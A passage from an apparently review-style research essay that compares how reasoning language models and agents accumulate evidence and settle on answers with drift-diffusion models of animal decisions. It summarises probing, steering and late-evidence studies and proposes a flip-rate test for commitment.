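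Editing hidden states had much less effect. The edits covered at most the last 12 tokens of reasoning before the forced move. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing a small part of the state with the corresponding part from another decision never produced the intended move. Replacing the whole 12-token state at the best layer produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

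These edits leave the rest of the reasoning in place, and later layers can still read the move from it. The researchers chose the location because a probe there predicted how decisive the agent was, a separate property from the move it preferred. Weak control at this location is therefore not evidence that the agent's hidden states are irrelevant to its choice.

### Gradual or sharp?

Okcu and colleagues describe stabilisation as gradual, whereas Scalena and colleagues found that most of the change in confidence usually occurred in one sentence. Both studies used gpt-oss-20b, so the model can't explain the disagreement. The spacing of the measurements can't explain it either, because Okcu and colleagues typically forced a move every 20 tokens, which is close to the average sentence length in their data of about 15 tokens.

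The main evidence for a gradual change is that the average probability of the move the agent eventually makes rises from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. But sudden jumps at different moments could produce the same curve when averaged, as with the firing of LIP neurons.

The definitions also place commitment at different moments. Suppose an agent chooses between two moves, and the probability of its eventual choice at successive checkpoints is 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Scalena and colleagues would put the boundary at the third checkpoint, where the probability jumps most. Okcu and colleagues would put it at the fifth, where the more likely move switches for the last time. Requiring the probability to stay above 0.8 would put it at the seventh. In the grid world, the median commitment point is 49% of the way through the reasoning under the last-switch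 definition and 65% under the 0.8 criterion.

Scalena and colleagues also kept only chains in which reasoning raised confidence by at least 0.5, so every chain they analyzed had a large rise that a single sentence could account for. The grid-world study had no such filter. When the agent eventually moved right, the average probability of that move was already 0.66 before any reasoning, so in most of these cases it could not have risen by 0.5.

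Some of the disagreement probably reflects a real difference between the tasks. In Scalena and colleagues' chains, confidence never fell back below its midpoint after the boundary. In the grid world, the preference had an 8.9% chance of switching again even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9. The model may have no answer to a math problem until it calculates one, and then it has little reason to drop it. In the grid world, all four moves are available from the start, and each can look best for a while as the agent traces different routes.

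Okcu and colleagues cite *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) in support of a gradual change, but that study's test doesn't distinguish a gradual change from a sudden one. The study measures confidence at eleven points in a chain and calls the chain *progressive* if the rank correlation between confidence and position is at least 0.4. A chain with no confidence at the first five points and full confidence at the last six has a correlation of 0.87, so it would count as progressive even though its confidence changed in a single jump.

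A better measure comes from Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*. If J is the amount by which the probabilities of the possible answers change at each of K steps, they compute

PR = (ΣJ)² / (K ΣJ²)

which is 1 when the change is spread evenly and 1/K when it all happens in one step. They calculate this for each chain, so averaging can't turn jumps into ramps. In sixteen models and four benchmarks, about half of the variance in PR was between chains from the same model on the same task. Sampling error adds to that share, but it suggests that a model can settle gradually on one problem and abruptly on the next. Applying this measure, along with the ratio of the largest jump to the second largest, to Okcu and colleagues' single decisions would show how much of the clash remains.

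### Action values that don't determine the action

Other agents choose badly even when their hidden states contain enough information to choose well. Luo, Pan and colleagues (*Represented but Not Used*, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-oss-20b in two environments. In the first, the agent crosses a 5-by-5 grid and can see only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists every cell it has seen so far. The second is WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that matches a description.

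The researchers first calculated how good each action was. In the grid, a move is better if it leaves a shorter route to the goal on the map seen so far, with unseen cells treated as open. In WebShop, for each candidate product, they ran the model 40 times from the click onward and averaged the rewards. They then trained linear probes to rank the actions from hidden states recorded before the model wrote anything, and compared the probes' choices with the model's.

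| Model | Grid: only probe right | Grid: only model right | WebShop: only probe right | WebShop: only model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37.5% | 0.1% | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% | 39.8% | 9.5% |

Luo, Pan and colleagues call this *value-policy dissociation*, meaning that the model represents which action is better but often doesn't choose it. In WebShop, the model picked the better of two products 49 to 55% of the time, which is close to chance.

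It is less clear that the models had computed these values themselves, because the researchers trained the probe on the correct rankings, and it could have learned to combine simpler facts, such as where the goal is and which neighbouring cells are blocked. Their baseline for the grid was city-block distance, which ignores obstacles. The probe beat it where the agent had to make a detour, but a linear classifier given the map, the agent's position and the goal would be a fairer comparison. If that classifier ranked moves as well as the probe did, the result would show that the model encodes the map rather than the value of each move.

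A probe could read an action's value from the models' hidden states, but pushing those states along the probe's direction had weak and inconsistent effects on the choice. The researchers then measured how hidden states change when an action's value changes, for example when the prompt marks a cell as blocked instead of free. Adding these changes in later layers shifted the models' preferences more reliably.

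Using this method to push the model towards whichever action the probe favoured at each step raised success on 100 grid maps from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% for gpt-oss-20b and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen2.5-32B's average reward in WebShop rose from 0.358 to 0.452. These gains show that this information can be used to steer choices, but the probe, which was trained on correct rankings, determined the direction of every push. The steered Qwen2.5-7B agent also still failed on 70% of the maps, although the probe ranked the best move first in about 98% of the grid states tested.

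Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B moved back and forth between the same cells in 81.2% of its grid runs. An agent in this loop may choose each move with high confidence and still have no lasting commitment to a route, because each step is a new decision that can reverse the last one.

### Evidence that doesn't lead to stopping

An agent can likewise fail to act on its own judgments of the evidence. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. One useless result is weak evidence that the tool has failed, but several in a row are strong evidence, so an agent that integrates evidence should become more likely to stop searching with each further useless result.

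The agents recognised 97 to 100% of the failing tool's results as useless, but five of the seven answered at most 7% of questions after five useless results in a row. Most kept searching until they ran out of actions. They could often have done better by stopping. When the researchers made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer at that point, it was right on 114 of 284 questions.

Simply checking whether agents stop more often after more useless results would be misleading, because useless results also build up with time. A simulated agent that stopped by the clock scored highly on the researchers' original measure of integration. They therefore compared histories of the same length:

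Δ = P(answers, if every result was useless) − P(answers, if an earlier result was useful but the latest was not)

An agent that stops because of an unbroken run of useless results has a positive Δ, and one that stops based only on how many steps it has taken has a Δ of zero. In the four open models, Δ was between −0.11 and −0.02. A negative value can be reasonable, since an agent that has found something useful has more reason to answer. But in a separate analysis of the three smaller models that allowed for this, further useless results still did not make the models more likely to stop.

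When the prompt stated a limit of eight actions, the smaller models mostly answered on the eighth. When the researchers doubled the limit, the answers moved to the sixteenth. The deadline, rather than a bound on evidence, determined when these models answered, which makes the task interrogation rather than free response. Δ became clearly positive in all four models, at 0.33 to 0.37, only when the software running the agent allowed only an answer after five useless results in a row. That rule is a bound on accumulated evidence, but it is outside the model.

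Agents don't always respond too little to new evidence. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models chose successive batches of experiments, and the first results seem to have overwritten most of their prior beliefs. The researchers conclude that the models were not entrenched in those beliefs.

Even when new evidence has no effect, the agent may not have committed to anything. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) placed the solution to a task where coding agents would find it. In over 96% of the SWE-Bench runs where two models saw the solution but did not use it, they never acknowledged it. The agents seem not to have registered that the solution was relevant, rather than to have considered and rejected it. A test of commitment therefore needs a control in which the same evidence appears earlier in the run. If the evidence changes the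 agent's choice at step 2 but not at step 10, the agent may have committed in between. If it changes nothing at either step, the test can't date a commitment.

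## Where the comparison with animal decisions breaks down

The drift-diffusion model has six elements: evidence, noise, a running total, a penalty for delay, a bound and a response. A rat listening to clicks has a plausible counterpart to each. A recurrent agent trained on a similar task has most of them, largely because researchers design the task to supply them. A language model that reasons in text differs on nearly all six.

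| | Animal | Recurrent agent | Reasoning language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Gone once seen or heard | Gone after a few frames | Stays readable in the context |
| Noise | In the senses and neurons | Often only in the stimulus | Enters when a program samples a token |
| Running total | Neural activity | Hidden state | Optional, often written out |
| Cost of time | Later reward | Set by the discount rate | None unless training adds one |
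| Bound | Inferred from neurons and choices | Training may produce one | Reasoning can run on long after the answer settles |
| Response | One movement | One action | Text, which may contain more reasoning |

### Re-reading instead of accumulating

A rat that uses a click a second after hearing it must have stored something about it, and a running total takes little memory. An LSTM agent watching dots must likewise store whatever it needs from before its last few frames. A transformer can still attend to every letter and search result in its context, so it can wait until it has to answer and then go back over all the evidence.

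This changes what an uneven integration kernel means. When a rat gives early clicks little weight, its running total has probably leaked and the information is lost. A language model that underweights early letters still has them in its context, which is why thinking could flatten the kernels in the letter-counting task. Re-reading doesn't guarantee even weights, though. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, turning on a reasoning trace reduced the extra influence of evidence placed first by only about 0.5 decibans, a factor of 1.12 in the odds.

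Researchers can tell an accumulator from a model that re-reads by removing the evidence just before the answer, because only the model that re-reads still needs it. Shan and colleagues' erasure experiment came close to this test. The model no longer needed the original records because its written list served as a running total.

### What a transformer can count without writing

In principle, a transformer can do the letter task without keeping a running total. Suppose one attention head spreads its weight evenly over the letters and reads +1 for each A and −1 for each B. With 22 As and 18 Bs, its output is 4/40 = 0.10, and the positive sign means there are more As. The head weights every letter equally, as a perfect integrator would, but it averages them in one parallel step.

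Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) proved in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that a single transformer layer can count exactly if its hidden state has at least as many dimensions as there are kinds of token. Each kind then gets its own direction, so the counts don't interfere. If there are at least twice as many kinds as dimensions, the worst-case error of this method grows at least as fast as the square root of the sequence length. Gemini and Gemma models also counted well with a two-letter alphabet and worse as the variety of tokens grew. The letter task uses a small alphabet, so the models' poor direct answers on it probably reflect what they learned rather than a limit of the architecture.

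A transformer's general limits come from its fixed number of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys these limits by comparing transformers with circuits. If the precision of its numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer that writes nothing before its answer can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, so a single gate can decide which of two letters is more common. With fixed precision, the transformer is limited to what such circuits can solve without majority gates, so it cannot make exact majority decisions on arbitrarily long inputs.

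Fixed depth limits how many updates a model can make in sequence. If a total is stored at layer 10 for one letter, the next letter's hidden state can use it only from layer 11 upward. Each update uses a layer, so a 36-layer model can make at most about 36 in a row. Counting avoids this limit because the model can add the letters in parallel. Following a ball under five cups as someone swaps them is much harder, because the effect of each swap depends on where the earlier ones left the ball. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a fixed-depth transformer can't solve problems of this kind at every length without writing out intermediate steps, unless two classes of circuits that most researchers believe to be different are the same. Extra width is not a practical substitute for depth, because it would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input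 length, according to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025).

Writing removes the depth limit because the model reads each written token back in at its bottom layer. A model that writes the ball's position after each swap has all its layers available for the next one. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), this raises the number of computations that can follow one another from the depth of the network to the number of written steps. A few steps add little. For 1,000 swaps, a logarithmic number of steps would be about 10 tokens, which leaves the model within TC⁰, while a number proportional to the swaps is enough to track the ball. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) links the same depth limit to poor performance on multi-step tasks when models can't write.

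A chain of thought is the closest thing a transformer has to a recurrent state, but it isn't much like x, the accumulated evidence in the drift-diffusion model. Each new value of x replaces the last, but when a model keeps a running count in its chain of thought, the earlier counts stay in the text and the model can check them.

Even a bound doesn't require step-by-step accumulation. In principle, one layer could compute the running count at every letter, and later layers could find the first letter where it reached +5 or −5. The model would process the whole sequence, but its choices would exactly match those of a bounded accumulator, including the extra weight on early evidence, so behaviour alone could not distinguish the two.

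### Noise, hurry and stopping

In the drift-diffusion model, new noise enters at every moment and much of it cancels out. A transformer's pass through its layers is deterministic, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, and the randomness usually comes from sampling the next token, which then becomes part of the input. When a monkey misreads one flicker of the dots, its total is slightly off, and later flickers dilute the mistake. A model that writes "the train leaves at 9" instead of 8 keeps that sentence in its context, and can later correct the error or build on it.

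A model's probability for an answer is not equivalent to the share of trials on which a monkey looks left. With sampling turned off, a model that gives one of two answers a probability of 51% will choose it every time.

A slow answer delays a monkey's next reward, and discounting makes later rewards worth less to Wispinski and colleagues' agents. A language model rewarded only for correct answers in training faces no penalty for extra tokens, so there is no reason to expect it to stop as soon as it is confident. Telling it to hurry doesn't reliably produce the monkeys' speed-accuracy trade-off either. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) inserted a request to answer faster partway through the reasoning. Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b generally wrote less, but on hard problems they sometimes stopped almost at once and gave a wrong answer, whereas a lower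 decision bound should shorten decisions more evenly. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, this abrupt stopping occurred in 30.5% of runs when the request came 30% of the way through, and in 4.6% when it came at 90%.

The bound is hard to find because the marker that ends the reasoning may come just after the answer settles or long after it, depending on the task and the model. Scalena and colleagues found that reasoning often continues long after the answer has settled. But on the arithmetic problems in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, models could often answer correctly from the prompt alone, became less able to answer partway through the reasoning, and settled on the correct answer only near the end.

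The marker that closes the reasoning doesn't always end deliberation either. When Wu and colleagues closed the reasoning early on hard problems, models often kept reasoning in the answer, which could be up to ten times its usual length. In programming tasks, the models reasoned in code comments. A forced answer is like an interrogation trial only if the model can't continue reasoning in its answer.

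### Stabilisation is not commitment

The comparison is weakest for commitment. Luo and colleagues could test whether later evidence had lost its influence because clicks continued after the inferred moment of commitment. In most studies of reasoning models, the model receives the whole question before it starts reasoning and gets no new evidence afterwards, so researchers can measure only stabilisation. Zhang and colleagues use "commitment" in their title, but the term in their appendix, "retrospective stabilization time", is more accurate.

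Cox and colleagues provide an example of how far apart the two can be. They replaced the chain of thought with ellipses and found that at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Most answers therefore didn't depend on the reasoning. But when they substituted incorrect reasoning on the anachronism task, more than half of the answers flipped in every model. This was a task where a probe could read the answer almost perfectly from the prompt. The answers had formed before the reasoning began and were still open to change. (Incorrect reasoning is an argument rather than new evidence, so this isn't quite the test that Luo and colleagues ran.)

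### The missing test

The direct test is to stop a run at step k, insert decisive evidence for a different answer, let the run continue, and see whether the choice flips. Repeating this many times at each step gives a flip rate F(k).

Suppose an agent spends 15 steps diagnosing a software bug, and whenever it is forced to answer from step 5 onward, it says "the cache". Researchers then insert a test result that rules out the cache and points to the parser. When they insert it at step 8, 90% of runs switch to the parser, but at step 12 only 10% do. Researchers using truncation alone would date the agent's commitment to step 5, even though most runs still respond to new evidence at step 8. If commitment means no longer responding to such evidence, it mostly happens between steps 8 and 12.

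Two controls put these rates on a scale. Some runs would switch after any interruption, so the researchers also insert neutral text and record the flip rate N(k). Some runs would miss the evidence whenever it arrived, so they also supply it at the start. The share of the evidence's normal influence that remains at step k is

(F(k) − N(k)) / (F(0) − N(0))

Suppose neutral text flips the answer in 5% of runs at every step, and evidence given at the start produces the new answer in 95% of runs. This share is then 94% at step 8 and 6% at step 12.

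A flip rate of 50% at step 10 would be ambiguous. Half of the runs might have committed, or every run might be equally likely to switch or stay. Copying each run many times at step 10 would distinguish these cases, because if half of the runs had committed, the copies of any one run would nearly all switch or nearly all stay.

The evidence also has to vary in strength. An unbounded accumulator whose log odds stand at 6 will keep its choice after contrary evidence worth 4 but reverse it after contrary evidence worth 8, while a committed system will keep its choice in both cases. Finally, the agent needs enough steps left to act on what it has learned, or running out of time will look like commitment.

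### Studies that come close

No published study seems to have run this whole test, but several have run parts of it. Wu and colleagues came closest. They gave models an altered problem, then sent an update restoring the original after 10 to 90% of the usual reasoning. For example, one update changed the grid in a path problem from 18-by-18 to 8-by-8. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when updates came late. The models often treated the update as suspect and kept working on the old problem, although gpt-oss did this much less than the others.

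On two easier sets of mathematics problems, the loss of accuracy disappeared when Wu and colleagues followed the update with a sentence, in the model's own voice, confirming that it came from the user. The models could still use the late evidence and had been rejecting it, even though the loss looked like evidence losing its influence. A process that has reached an absorbing bound can't use late evidence at all. On harder mathematics and programming problems, part of the loss remained. The study also measured accuracy rather than flips, so some errors may have come from models that accepted the update and then failed to solve the problem.

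In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models that accept images reason about a picture, then swapped it, without telling them, for a similar one with a different correct answer. They added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the figure again" and let the model continue. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking on the new picture for each share of the old reasoning that the researchers kept. In the 0% row, the model saw only the new picture.

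| Old reasoning kept | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.0% | 94.5% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 58.5% |
| 50% | 53.5% | 39.0% |
| 75% | 40.5% | 27.0% |
| 100% | 29.5% | 22.5% |

The decline is steady, and the curve is roughly what the missing test would produce. But the old reasoning describes the old picture, so keeping more of it also keeps more of the old evidence. The loss was also reversible. With all the reasoning kept, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 34.1% to 85.4% when the request to look again came as a new message from the user. In a smaller model, doubling the attention to the picture raised accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%.

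Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, found a similar dependence on how the model is asked. They let models reason from one version of a text and then replaced it with a version that supported another answer. When the models had to answer directly from their finished reasoning, they repeated the outdated conclusion in 65.6 to 87.0% of conflicts. For Qwen3-14B on one benchmark, the answer followed the new text in:

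- 14.1% of conflicts when it answered directly from its finished reasoning
- 12.9% when an added instruction told it to check the reasoning against the text
- 60.1% when a separate request supplied the old reasoning and then the new text
- 86.6% when it reasoned again with the old reasoning as possibly outdated notes

The last two are best treated as second decisions, and even in animals a second decision can reverse the first. Only the first two are relevant to commitment within a run, and in those the model had to answer immediately. Much of the difference also came from the order of the text. When the separate request put the new text before the old reasoning, the share that followed the new text fell by 31.3 percentage points.

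Other studies apply pressure or evidence after a model has given a complete answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving up a correct answer when the user objects without new information from correcting a wrong answer when evidence arrives. Only the second shows that a model responds to evidence. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) uses a contradicting document as the later evidence, but the researchers wrote the first answer into the conversation, so the model had not just reached it.

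Some flips happen by chance rather than because of pressure or evidence. If a model gives answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, two independent answers will differ 42% of the time. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measures this instability by replaying conversations with the challenge deleted. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the weighted flip rate without any challenge reached 26%. When their first answer was one they rarely gave, most models tended to return to their usual answer almost regardless of the challenge's content. A late-evidence test that counted these returns would overestimate the evidence's influence.

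*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that partial evidence made models less likely to repeat a wrong candidate answer. When the candidate was worded confidently, models repeated it in 81.8% of definite answers if the accompanying text was neutral, and in 53.2% if the text contained partial evidence. With hedged wording, the figures were 58.6% and 29.5%. The models received the evidence at only one point, so the results can't show when it would have stopped affecting their answers.

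Research agents also find contrary evidence without any intervention. In *DeepRewind* (2026), a baseline agent later collected evidence that invalidated 31.7% of the conclusions it had accepted, compared with 13.1% for a system designed to delay and undo such conclusions. These cases would be a natural place to look for commitment, because the agent finds the new evidence itself.

### What artificial networks make easier

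Despite these differences, artificial networks are in many ways better subjects than animals. Researchers can restart an open model from a saved point, which let Xue and colleagues ensure that the model had received the same information before its direct and reasoned answers. Researchers can also force many choices during a single decision, whereas they can interrupt a monkey only once per trial. Okcu and colleagues collected 98,310 forced choices this way. And researchers can change only one thing, as Scalena and colleagues did when they altered the numbers in a chain of thought.

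These advantages mostly disappear with closed models. Wu and colleagues couldn't insert updates into the native reasoning of proprietary models because the companies' interfaces don't allow it. Instead, they asked GPT-5.4-Mini to write its reasoning as part of its answer, and the model performed far below its normal level.

There is also a good case for keeping the vocabulary of animal decisions even where the mechanism differs. Psychologists fitted drift-diffusion models to people's response times long before anyone had recorded a plausible decision variable in a neuron, and the models were still useful for describing behaviour. Xue and colleagues used the integration kernel to describe behaviour too, and found a bias towards the last few letters that an accuracy score would not have shown.

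"Decision variable" and "change of mind" are also safe to use if researchers say how they measured them. "Bound" and "commitment" need more care because they imply a prediction about evidence that arrives later. That prediction is untested for a model that has only been given a fixed question.
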